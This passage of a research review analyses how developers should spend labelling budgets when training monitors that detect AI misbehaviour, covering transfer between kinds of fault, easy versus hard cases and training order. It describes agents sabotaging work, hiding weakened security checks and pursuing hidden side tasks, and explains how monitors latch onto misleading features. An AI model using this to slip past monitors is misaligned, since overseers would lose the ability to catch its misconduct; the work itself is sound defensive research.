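*R* is the half-gain size for the mixture divided by the half-gain size for the kind's own examples, or roughly the number of mixed examples needed to match one example of the right kind. If all kinds substitute for each other, *R* is 1, and if none do, it equals the number of kinds in the mixture. *G* is the share of the full mixture's AUROC gain that remains when the kind's own examples are left out. *T* is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others, where 0.5 means no transfer.

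| Concept | Examples | *R* | *G* | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations (4 kinds) | Generated | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | Real | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies (4 kinds) | Generated | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| | Real | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Instruction following (6 kinds) | Generated | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| | Real | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Differences in coverage account for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other two concepts on generated examples, and 66% on real ones, when the gap is measured on a log scale.

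The high-stakes data comes in four very different kinds: chatbot conversations, clinical documents, dialogues between doctors and patients, and logs of tool calls. In all of them the probe has to judge how much depends on the outcome, and labels from three kinds gave 95% of the gain on the fourth. Labelling more kinds therefore adds little here, because a developer who had labelled only some of them would have covered most of the rest.

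"Did not follow the instruction" covers several unrelated faults: refusing a harmless request, repeating the answer to an earlier question, contradicting a document the user supplied, or giving the answer that a stereotype suggests. A probe trained on real refusals did little better than chance on every other kind, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the wording of a refusal. Another thousand refusals would not train it to detect a repeated answer, so the labelled examples need to cover more kinds of fault.

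Transfer can also work in only one direction. Training the probe on refusals barely helped it on the other five kinds, but training it on those five produced 85% of the gain on refusals. A developer who already had labels for the other five could therefore buy few for refusals, but one who had only refusals would still need labels for all the other kinds.

Many monitors are probably more like the instruction probe than the high-stakes one, because "misaligned" also covers unrelated faults. The MOOD results from Feng and colleagues are consistent with this. Training on more types of failure helped a lot with unseen scheming but hardly at all with insecure code.

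A fixed-size comparison within Checkervarty's study gives similar results. A general prompt gave the model writing the data a definition of the concept. A detailed prompt also described each kind and asked for one kind at a time. With 590 examples from each prompt, the detailed one raised the average AUROC on Gemma from 0.71 to 0.84 for instruction following and from 0.88 to 0.93 for high-stakes situations. For harmful replies, it stayed at 0.89. The descriptions also covered the format of the test conversations, so breadth may not explain all of the improvement.

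A developer would not have predicted these results from looking at the kinds, or even at their activations. The average directions separating positive from negative examples in Gemma's activations differed about as much between high-stakes kinds as between instruction kinds. The developer has to train a probe on one kind and test it on another to find out how well it transfers.

### Bad cases and harmless ones

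Half of Checkervarty's examples were positive, so a half-gain size of 7 to 17 corresponds to about four to nine bad cases of a given kind. Harmless cases are usually much easier to get, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether extra ones help. It trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers, using either equal numbers of bad and harmless examples or a few bad examples with many harmless ones (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

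With 1 to 10 bad examples, the surplus of harmless examples raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 bad examples, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. On spam text messages, which the probes had not trained on, the extra harmless emails reduced recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.03 with few bad examples and 0.06 with more. Extra harmless cases can therefore help within a domain when bad ones are scarce, but they don't replace harmless cases from the other domains where the monitor will be used.

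### A worked split

Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor has to cover six kinds, that *k* is 1 and *m* is 10 for each, and that the developer has 240 labels. If labels on one kind don't help with the others, putting 40 on each gives 40/(40 + 10), or 80% of the possible gain in every kind. Putting all 240 on one kind gives 240/250, or 96%, in that kind and nothing in the other five. Compared with the even split, that is 16 percentage points more in one kind and 80 fewer in each of the others.

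If the kinds substitute fully, a label helps equally wherever it comes from, so both purchases give 96% everywhere. Real cases will often lie between these extremes. The middle row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which a label from another kind counts as a quarter of a label from the right kind.

| Value of a label from another kind | 40 labels on each of six kinds | 240 labels on one kind |
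|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% in each | 96% in one, 0% in five |
| A quarter of a label | 90% in each | 96% in one, 86% in five |
| A full label | 96% in each | 96% in each |

Even this modest transfer removes most of the disadvantage of buying labels in fewer kinds. If adding five more kinds means building five more test environments, a developer might reasonably accept 86% instead of 90%. But the middle row is optimistic in assuming that enough labels from other kinds will produce the full gain. In Checkervarty's real examples, the other instruction kinds produced only about half of it.

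The example also shows how quickly the benefit of adding labels to one kind shrinks. Without transfer, doubling a kind's labels from 40 to 80 raises its share of the gain from 80% to 89%, and doubling them again adds only 5 points.

### The same number of transcripts from more sources

Checkervarty's largest training sets had 590 examples, while Hollinsworth and colleagues studied the same choice with thousands. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or format and at most 8,000 transcripts. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

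To separate breadth from quantity, they fixed the number of training transcripts and varied the number of families. With 6,000 transcripts, a probe could train on 6,000 from one family, 2,000 from each of three, or about 214 from each of 28. They used totals of 3,000, 6,000, 15,000 and 39,000 transcripts. At the larger totals they left out the smallest numbers of families, because no family had enough transcripts. For each combination of total and number of families, they drew ten random orderings of the families and trained four probe designs, from averaged linear probes with about 25,000 weights to a small transformer with 7.3 million. They trained 640 probes in total, all on Qwen3.5-397B, and tested them on hidden side tasks in SHADE-Arena.

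Of 108 comparisons between a larger and a smaller number of families, 16 showed a gain from more families with a 95% interval above zero, and one showed a loss of 0.003. If the number of families made no difference, chance would produce about three such gains, so the effect is probably real but limited. Fifteen of the 16 gains occurred at 6,000 transcripts, and nine of those were AUROC gains of 0.016 to 0.049 over training on a single family. The number of families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015 at 15,000 transcripts and by at most 0.005 at 39,000. At 3,000, the results varied too much between orderings to support a conclusion.

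More transcripts continued to help. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four probe designs on each of three large models, using either 39,000 transcripts or the full 152,980. The larger set improved all 12 combinations, and for nine of them the interval for the gain was entirely above zero. Eleven of the gains were between 0.0005 and 0.026, and the other was 0.175, for small neural networks reading Kimi K3.

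Whether such gains are worth the money depends on the price of a label and how good the monitor already is. Going from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 halves the chance of ranking a harmless case above a bad one. But the extra 114,000 transcripts would cost about $114,000 even at $1 a label, and about $20 million at the earlier price of $172 per agent transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues could afford them because they built most of the dataset by adding questions to existing data.

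### Whether the two studies agree

Breadth appears to matter a great deal in one study and very little in the other. Transfer could explain the difference, though this is an inference, because Hollinsworth and colleagues did not report how well a probe trained on one family does on another. In nearly all the FIBS families, the probe is trained to judge whether the final reply contradicts something earlier in the transcript. In 19 of the 28, that reply answers an added follow-up question, and the researchers added a similar question to the test transcripts. The families may therefore be about as interchangeable as the high-stakes kinds, in which case adding more should change little.

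The studies also seem to disagree about when more data stops helping, partly because they define saturation differently. Checkervarty treats a curve as saturated when no further doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 AUROC. On Qwen3.5-397B, going from 39,000 transcripts to 152,980, almost two doublings, added between 0.003 and 0.010 in total, so those probes were already saturated by Checkervarty's standard. Two of the designs on Kimi K3 were not, so a probe with more weights, or one that reads a different model, may need far more data than Checkervarty's curves suggest.

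The FIBS diversity experiment measured performance only on hidden side tasks. A family that adds nothing there could still matter for another type of lie, and Natarajan and colleagues found that the type of deception in the training data made a large difference across their ten datasets. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on hidden goals and political falsehoods, but did not vary the number of families there. A stronger test would also score the 640 probes from the diversity experiment on those sets.

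Checkervarty's study has several targets but only three concepts, and none of them involves an agent sabotaging its work. New kinds were also easy to add in that study, because each needed only a few sentences in a prompt. A developer who pays experts to write guidelines for every new kind faces a different trade-off. Both studies used probes, so they don't show how training on more kinds affects fine-tuned text monitors.

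### Fine-tuned monitors and reward models

Breadth may matter more for a fully fine-tuned monitor than for a probe. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a whole language model to judge whether answers were correct. With one training task it generalised worse than the probes, but with all 14 it reached 78% on the unfamiliar tasks, against 69% to 70% for the probes. A fine-tuned model can learn more from varied data than a probe can, but it can also more easily learn the quirks of a narrow dataset.

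Guard models, which are fine-tuned monitors for unsafe conversations, can also learn from few examples if those examples are varied. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a safety dataset called WildGuardMix. For each label, another model, DeepSeek-R1, had explained why the conversation was harmful or harmless. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of alarms that are real). The average F1 across safety benchmarks was 0.841 after training on the full dataset and 0.828 after training on 500 random examples.

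The 500-example model went through its data 50 times, however. In another experiment all the models made the same number of passes, normally five in this study, and the small sets did much worse:

| Training examples | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 |

Fifty passes over 500 examples process 25,000 training examples, the same number as five passes over 5,000. Much of the apparent shortage of labels was therefore due to too little training. A developer comparing small and large sets of labels should train both monitors for the same number of steps, or the pilot will exaggerate the value of more labels.

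The 500 examples were a random sample from a dataset with many categories of harm, so the experiment reduced the number of labels per category while largely preserving the range of categories. It doesn't show that 500 examples of one category would be enough. The explanations also gave the model more to learn from than bare labels would. They could be short, since cutting them to one sentence left the average F1 at 0.841. A developer could have a model write one-sentence explanations for existing labels before paying for new ones.

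Reward-model studies that vary only the breadth of the data while holding the labeling budget fixed are hard to find. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) comes closest. It studies process reward models, which judge each step of a solution, and concludes that the variety of problems matters more than the number of labelled steps. But it bases this on comparing two datasets, PRM800K and 100,000 examples from NuminaMath that a model had labelled. The datasets differ in more than variety, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety.

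Research on training models to write solutions has a cleaner design but points the other way. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) kept the total at about 64,000 worked solutions and varied the number of problems they covered, from 500 with 128 solutions each to 16,000 with four each. Average accuracy barely changed across four base models and five benchmarks. All the problems were mathematical, so one may have substituted well for another. The models were also learning to solve problems rather than to judge solutions.

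*Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) separates the error of a trained language model into a part that depends only on the number of distinct prompts and a part that shrinks as each prompt gets more responses. By analogy, 20 agent transcripts from one simulated website all share its layout, tools and task. If a monitor's mistakes vary more between websites than between runs on the same website, the developer should pay for another website. The paper estimates both kinds of variation from only tens of prompts with several responses each, and a developer could do the same with a few runs in each existing environment.

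### Measuring transfer before buying more

Checkervarty recommends measuring transfer on a small set before deciding how much data to make. The same test can guide a purchase of human labels:

1. List the kinds the monitor has to cover. For each, describe the situation, what goes wrong in a bad case, and what a similar harmless case looks like.
2. Collect about 40 labelled cases of each kind, half of them bad, and tag every case with its kind.
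3. Train a probe on each kind separately and calculate its AUROC on every other kind. Put the results in a table with a row for each training kind and a column for each test kind.
4. Average the results to get *T*, and estimate *R* as 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*), where *K* is the number of kinds.
5. For each kind, train one monitor on all the other kinds and another that also gets half of this kind's cases. Compare them on the other half.

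The formula in step 4 is a straight line from *R* = 1 at *T* = 1, where the kinds substitute fully for each other, to *R* = *K* at *T* = 0.5, where nothing carries over. Its estimates were within a factor of two of the measured *R* for 12 of 14 kinds on real examples and 8 of 13 on generated examples.

Multiplying *R* by the half-gain size for a single kind gives the half-gain size for the whole mixture. As an invented example, suppose there are six kinds, *T* is 0.6, and one kind alone has a half-gain size of 12. Then *R* is 5 and the mixture's half-gain size is 60, so with *k* equal to 1 the developer needs about 240 labels for 80% of the gain. If *T* were 0.95, *R* would be 1.5 and 72 labels would be enough. These totals are for a mixture that includes every kind.

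*T* helps decide how many labels to buy in total, but not which kind needs the most. Among the six instruction kinds, it was almost uncorrelated with how much data each one needed. Step 5 tests this more directly. If a kind's own cases clearly improve the monitor, the developer should buy more of them, and if they don't, a few are enough. The columns of the table in step 3 also help, because they show how well training on the other kinds carries over to each one. The rows show how well training on each kind carries over to the others, which can be very different, as it was for refusals.

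With 20 bad and 20 harmless cases, an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.14, so the developer shouldn't act on one cell of the table alone. Generated cases are cheaper but tend to make transfer look better than it is. For instruction following, *T* was 0.80 on generated cases and only 0.59 on real ones. A developer who relied on the generated figure would estimate an *R* of 3 instead of about 5 and buy too few labels.

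The test takes 240 labels for six kinds, which would cost about $240 for short prompts and $41,000 for agent transcripts. Most of that money isn't wasted, because the same cases can go into the training set afterwards. If transcripts are expensive to label, the developer can start with the two or three kinds that seem least alike. If a probe trained on one works well on the others, there is less reason to pay for labels of every kind. If it fails, the developer should label at least a few cases of every kind before paying for more labels of any one kind.

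## Easy, hard or mixed cases, and in what order

Within a single kind, some cases are much easier to judge than others. A coding agent that deletes a log file after the user told it not to is an easy case. An agent that hides a weakened security check inside a long, otherwise useful code change is a hard one. A developer who plans to buy 40 labels for a kind still has to decide how many to use on hard cases.

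Hard cases cost more to label because annotators spend longer on them, and annotators also make more mistakes on them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that experts correctly answer about 90% of the questions in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, but at most 72% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. Models that label data also make more mistakes on hard cases. In *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.3 70B picked the better of two summaries less accurately on pairs where human annotators had been less confident.

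Wrong labels reduce the value of a dataset by more than their share of it. Suppose annotators mark bad cases 1 and harmless ones 0, and flip a share *p* of the labels at random. The average label is then 1 − *p* for bad cases and *p* for harmless ones, so the gap between the two groups shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2*p*. The number of examples needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to one over the gap squared, so *n* noisy labels are worth about *n*(1 − 2*p*)² correct ones. At an error rate of 10%, 100 labels are worth about 64 correct ones, and at 20%, about 36. If the error rate is 20% for hard cases and 10% for easy ones, and a hard label costs twice as much, the developer pays about 3.6 times as much to get the same amount of information from hard labels as from easy ones.

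Labeling errors on hard cases may also be systematic. If every annotator misses the same well-hidden change, the monitor will learn to miss it too, however many labels the developer buys.

### Hard for people and hard for models

A case that people find hard may be easy for a monitor, and the reverse. Annotators' time and disagreement give a rough measure of difficulty for people. For models, researchers have borrowed the Rasch model from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

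*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher, 88% if two units higher, and 12% if two units lower. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain who got which questions right.

For each of six benchmarks, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used published results from more than 4,000 language models to estimate how difficult every question was. It then compared these estimates with human measures such as school grade, answer length and number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak, and they varied between benchmarks. The number of reasoning steps, for example, correlated with estimated difficulty at 0.49 in GSM8K (school maths problems) and at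 −0.08 in MATH (competition problems).

A developer can use this idea with five or ten cheap monitors instead of thousands of models. If the monitors are built from different prompts and base models, that is enough to roughly sort a pilot's labelled cases by difficulty. When the same monitors have judged every case, counting how many got each one wrong gives the same order as Rasch difficulty. On unlabelled cases, the developer can only see where the monitors disagree, which is a weaker guide because they may all make the same mistake.

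### Training only on easy cases

If easy labels taught a monitor to handle hard cases, the developer could avoid most of the expense. Hase and colleagues tested this on question answering. They compared three versions of a model on hard questions: one trained on easy questions, one trained on the same number of hard questions, and one with no training on the task. They summarised each comparison as the supervision gap recovered:

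(easy-trained accuracy − untrained accuracy) / (hard-trained accuracy − untrained accuracy)

If, for example, the three models scored 58%, 60% and 50%, easy training would have recovered 8 of the 10 points between the lowest and highest scores, or 80%. The ratio doesn't show how large that gap was. Recovering 80% of a two-point gap would be weak evidence about whether labels matter at all.

The experiments covered four datasets, with questions from third-grade science to college-level mathematics and physics, and seven measures of difficulty. Most used Llama 2 70B. The researchers put at most ten examples in the prompt, or trained a linear probe or a small set of added weights on 160 examples. Easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. Hase and colleagues suggest that the model had already acquired the relevant knowledge in pretraining, and that a few correct examples of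 any difficulty were enough to bring it out.

The effect was weaker when the training examples were much easier than the test questions. On college-level science questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%.

Hase and colleagues also compared costs, training linear probes on 10 to 320 examples and assuming that a hard example cost twice as much as an easy one. For the same money, easy examples gave better accuracy on hard questions more often than not. In another test, hard examples were mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. On MMLU, easy examples became the better choice once 10% of their labels and 20% of the hard examples' labels were wrong.

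These probes closely resemble monitors, because they read a model's activations and scored each candidate answer. But the researchers could only test on hard questions with reliable answers, so the results may not extend to cases that almost no annotator can judge, such as very well-hidden sabotage.

Results on chess puzzles in 2023 were more mixed. Each puzzle has a rating based on how often human players solve it. Researchers fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family to find the best first move in puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they set between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, and often on those rated 1,500 or higher. But an average over the whole test set would have hidden that, on puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than models without the fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

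A monitor only has to judge what another model did, and judging may carry over to hard cases better than solving problems does. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to judge solutions to MATH problems, using only levels 1 to 3 of the dataset's five difficulty levels. They then sampled many solutions to each test problem and used the reward model's scores to weight the vote on the final answer. This beat a simple majority vote, and the advantage was greater on levels 4 and 5.

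The same approach worked for programming. Using a judge trained only on introductory problems to pick the best of 16 programs from Code Llama 34B raised average accuracy from 14.5% to 25.8% on interview-level problems and from 4.4% to 10.0% on competition problems. The baseline used no judge, so these results show that easy labels produced a useful judge, but not how much hard labels would have added.

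The benefit was much smaller when Sun and colleagues used a judge to train a model that solves the problems. In their best result, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3 but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5, or about three more of the roughly 260 problems at those two levels. The overall score of 34.0% still slightly exceeded the 33.0% of the best earlier model of this type, which had trained on all five levels.

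### Training on the hardest cases

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) recommend nearly the opposite. They let a model attempt each training problem several times, ranked the problems by how often it succeeded, and trained it on one tenth of them. The table shows the gain in accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points, for each choice of problems.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
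|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest problems helped most, but training on a random sample came within five points for every model. The data is therefore better evidence against labelling only easy cases than for labelling only the hardest. On a second task, tracking objects as they change places, the hardest tenth beat a random tenth by 4 to 15 points, but each training set held only about a dozen problems.

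Pikus and colleagues also report that training on the hardest problems was the only choice that improved results on AIME, a much harder maths competition. That test had 15 questions, so the improvement from 33.3% to 40.0% is one more question solved.

The training method explains much of the advantage. The researchers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success counts for +1.73 and each failure for −0.58. If all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This soon happens with easy problems. The weaker Llama model still failed many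 of them, which fits with its smaller differences.

A monitor trained on labels doesn't stop learning so abruptly, but it also learns more from hard examples, because confident mistakes change its weights most. Wrong labels have the same large effect, so a developer who keeps only the examples the monitor gets most wrong will also collect many labeling mistakes.

### Ten levels of difficulty

Most of these experiments divided their data into two or three difficulty levels, but Kordi and colleagues used their Rasch estimates to divide each benchmark into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families on one bin at a time and tested each model on the other nine.

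Training on one difficulty bin helped most on the bins next to it, and the benefit faded with distance in both directions. Models trained on the easiest questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, did well on other easy questions but much worse from the middle bins upward. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made models worse at easy questions than they were without any training. But training hardly changed results on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on GSM8K it carried over moderately well for Qwen models but not for most bins with Llama.

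Some benchmarks had small bins. The smallest benchmark has 756 questions, or about 76 per bin, so the accuracy on each bin has a margin of error of about 11 points. The models had also already learned to follow instructions, so a short round of further training could easily do more harm than good. Most importantly for a developer, Kordi and colleagues never trained on a mixture of bins, so their recommendation to cover a range of difficulties is sensible given their results but untested.

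### Why the results differ

| Study | Difficult for whom | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly people | Prompt examples, probes or light fine-tuning | Easy data recovered 70% to 100% of the gap |
| Sun and colleagues | People | Reward models that judge solutions | Judges trained on easy problems helped on hard ones |
| Pikus and colleagues | The model in training | Reinforcement learning | The hardest tenth beat the easiest by 4 to 31 points on GSM8K |
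| Kordi and colleagues | Thousands of other models | Full fine-tuning on one bin | Gains faded with distance and sometimes became losses |

Part of the conflict probably comes from how difficulty is measured. If human and model difficulty barely correlate, a set of questions that people find easy contains many that models find hard. Training on that set is then closer to training on a mixture, which would make easy data look better than it is. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found good generalization with a model-based measure of difficulty.

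The methods also differ in how much they train the model. A prompt with ten examples or a linear probe leaves the underlying model unchanged, so it can use what the model already knows but can't overwrite it. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and can fit the model to one level of difficulty at the expense of others. If this explanation is right, a developer can rely more on easy labels when training a probe than when fine-tuning a text monitor, though no study has compared the two directly on hard misbehaviour.

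Judging also seems to generalize better than solving. Monitors are more like the reward models of Sun and colleagues and the probes of Hase and colleagues, which did well when trained on easy data, than like the problem-solving models in the other two studies. But correctness in maths is a more uniform concept than misalignment, and a hard case of one kind of misalignment may not resemble an easy case of another at all.

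### When easy labels teach the wrong feature

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the most relevant warning for monitors. It considers a developer who has labels for an easy task but none for the hard task that matters. One method was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Others used no labels and looked for patterns in the model's activations or answers, and some combined the two approaches. The hard tasks ranged from checking maths solutions to spotting malicious computer commands.

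The researchers first tested the methods with a feature that stands out more than the truth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. But extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

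The methods also confused one judgment with another, even though the prompt named the right feature. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. When it asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the methods mostly followed toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

A small calculation shows how this can happen with easy training cases. The simplified probe described earlier is trained on theatrical lies and plain truths, with weight *w*₁ on deception and *w*₂ on theatricality. Suppose theatricality stands out three times as strongly in the activations, so *x*₂ is 3 instead of 1 for a theatrical response. The labels then fix only the sum *S* = *w*₁ + 3*w*₂, and the penalty on large weights is smallest when *w*₁ is *S*/10 and *w*₂ is 3*S*/10. On new data, a plain lie scores *S*/10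 and an honest but theatrical reply scores 9*S*/10, so the probe rates the honest reply as more deceptive than the lie.

Easy cases are especially likely to cause this problem, since they are often easy because several signs point to the same verdict. In a hard case the signs conflict, so the monitor learns from the label which of them to follow.

The second challenge was rare misbehaviour, because the unlabelled data that some methods learn from may contain no bad cases. When 99% or 100% of the command sequences in the training set were safe, none of the methods that used them scored above an AUROC of 0.75 at recognising malicious ones. The probe trained on number comparisons avoided the problem because it didn't use the unlabelled data. Although its labels had nothing to do with computer security, it reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

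For the third challenge, the researchers mixed the maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct label. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. But the solutions never accounted for as much as 60% of the variation in scores, and they would account for 50% if the scores for opinions varied just as much. A monitor with this fault would be as confident about transcripts with too little evidence as about clear ones.

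No method worked reliably on all three challenges. Combining easy labels with unlabelled hard data, or pooling many probes, helped only in some tests. Number comparisons differ from computer commands in subject as well as difficulty, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of difficulty. A developer with easy labels from the right domain should do better. The experiments also didn't include fine-tuned monitors.

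Even so, Canavan and colleagues warn that a developer with no labelled hard cases can't see that the monitor is following the wrong feature until it misses something serious. Some hard cases are therefore worth labelling even if they add little to training.

### The order of training

The choice of which cases to label affects the labeling cost, but changing the order in which the monitor sees them, known as a curriculum, requires no extra labels. The two are easy to confuse because a schedule that starts with easy cases and stops early also leaves out the hard ones.

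In the classic test of training order, *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They began each run with part of the data and gradually added the rest, starting with the easiest images, the hardest images or a random selection. With a normal amount of training, the order made no significant difference, and none of the schedules beat ordinary shuffled training.

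Starting with easy images helped when training was very short (1,760 steps or fewer instead of 17,600) and when some labels were wrong. When Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels, easy-first training won by a wide margin. However, the best schedules at 20% and 60% noise never reached the mislabelled images, so they in effect discarded the bad labels. A developer can also do this by rechecking or dropping suspicious labels.

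Theoretical findings are similar. In one case worked out in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021), easy-first training speeds up learning but only modestly improves the final result.

Lin and colleagues ran the closest recent test, on reward models. They built easy pairs by asking a model for one deliberately good response and one deliberately bad one. Hard pairs were two ordinary responses, and medium pairs combined an ordinary response with a deliberately good or bad one. They kept the total number of pairs fixed. To assess each reward model, they used it to train a language model and measured how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. The table averages these win rates over three base models and three tasks.

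| Pairs used to train the reward model | Order | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy only | None | 0.85 |
| Hard only | None | 0.87 |
| Hard only | Easier pairs first, by the reward model's own scores | 0.90 |
| Easy, medium and hard | Easier pairs first, by the reward model's own scores | 0.93 |
| Easy, medium and hard | Easy, then medium, then hard | 0.93 |

Mixing difficulty levels improved the average by about as much as ordering the pairs did. Across three ways of ordering the pairs, the mixture beat hard pairs alone in 26 of 27 comparisons and tied in the other. This is the best available evidence for labeling a range of difficulties. Mixing also suits a limited budget, because only the hard pairs needed an annotator. The way the researchers produced the other pairs already implied which response was better.

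Reversing the order lowered win rates considerably. On the two smaller base models, they were 0.88 to 0.95 with easy pairs first, 0.82 to 0.87 with the stages in random order, and 0.75 to 0.82 with hard pairs first. But Lin and colleagues shuffled whole stages rather than individual pairs, so each reward model still finished its training on a single level of difficulty. The study lacks a comparison with the same mixture fully shuffled, which is how most developers would train. The win rates also depend on a second round of training and a GPT-4o judge, so they are only indirect evidence about the reward models.

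Other recent work is less closely related to monitors. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained language models to give safe answers, moving from easier to harder examples. Compared with standard training, their method cut harmful responses to unfamiliar prompts by 13.6 percentage points on average. It also updated the reference model after each stage, so order alone may not explain the gain. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that a safety classifier scored 0.4 to 1.1 points lower without staged training, but the stages changed how the classifier reasoned, not how hard its examples were.

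There is thus very little evidence on whether easy-first training improves monitors. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that researchers often fail to specify how they score difficulty and seldom separate the effect of order from that of other parts of training. A developer should normally shuffle the data and train for long enough. If the hard labels are noisy, easy-first training and training on weak labels before expert ones are both worth trying, since neither needs new labels. There is little reason to start with the hardest cases.

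### Spreading the labels over difficulty levels

Difficulty for people differs from difficulty for models, so a developer can sort cases by both. The pilot shows which types of case the first monitors get wrong, and the annotators' time and disagreement show which ones people find hard. The table gives a hypothetical split of 40 labels for one kind.

| | Monitors are usually right | Monitors are often wrong |
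|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree quickly | 10 labels | 18 labels |
| Annotators are slow or disagree | 4 labels | 8 labels |

The largest share goes to cases that are clear to people but hard for the monitors, because these labels are cheap, usually correct and likely to change the monitor. The ten easy cases guard against the losses on easy questions that Kordi and colleagues saw after training on hard ones. Cases that are hard for both should get two or three annotators each, so the developer should start with a small batch. No experiment supports these exact numbers. The evidence supports only spreading the budget across the whole range of difficulty.

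Each batch should include harmless cases that are hard in the same way as the bad ones. For the agent that hides a weakened security check, a good match is an equally long code change that alters a security check for a legitimate reason. Otherwise the monitor may learn to flag every long change that touches security.

Whether to move more money into cases that people find hard depends on their price and on how well easy labels carry over. Suppose, as in the earlier split between kinds, that *n* labels produce a share *n*/(*n* + *m*) of the possible gain, with the same *m* for easy and hard labels. Suppose also that easy labels can never deliver more than a share *r* of the gain that hard labels can. If a hard label costs *c* times as much as an easy one, easy labels are the better buy when

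*r* > (*n* + *m*) / (*n* + *cm*)

where *n* is the number of easy labels the money would buy. The table shows this break-even value of *r* for an invented *m* of 20.

| Easy labels the money would buy | Hard labels cost twice as much | Hard labels cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 18% |
| 160 | 90% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 85% |

With a small budget, easy labels are the better choice unless they generalize poorly to hard cases. As the budget grows, the gains from easy labels level off, and hard labels become the better choice even if they cost much more. The developer can estimate *r* by training one monitor on 20 easy cases and another on 20 hard ones, then comparing both with an untrained monitor on separate hard cases. The estimate is rough with so few labels, and it will be too high if the hard labels contain many errors. It can still distinguish a recovery of 90% from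 one of 30% if the test set is large enough.

The clearest sign that the split is wrong is that the monitor keeps improving on easy cases while its recall on hard ones stays flat at the same alarm threshold. More easy labels won't raise that recall, so the next batch should be harder. An average over all cases can hide this problem, as it did with the chess puzzles, so the developer has to report results separately for each level of difficulty.

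If recall on easy cases drops after a batch of hard labels, the developer should first have someone recheck the labels for the cases the monitor gets wrong with the most confidence. If those labels are correct, the training set probably needs more easy cases.

The developer can check whether the monitor follows a misleading feature by editing about 20 cases in two ways. The first edit changes something noticeable but irrelevant, such as the tone or a user's expression of approval, and keeps the behaviour the same. The second removes the misbehaviour and changes nothing else. If the first edit moves the monitor's score more than the second, the monitor needs labelled cases in which the irrelevant feature and the behaviour point to different labels.

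The developer should also look at scores for cases that annotators could not settle. If these are as extreme as the scores for clear cases, reviewers shouldn't treat a high score as strong evidence. The developer needs to repeat all of these checks when the monitored model changes, since the same easy labels gave an AUROC of 0.87 on one Llama model and 0.67 on a smaller one.

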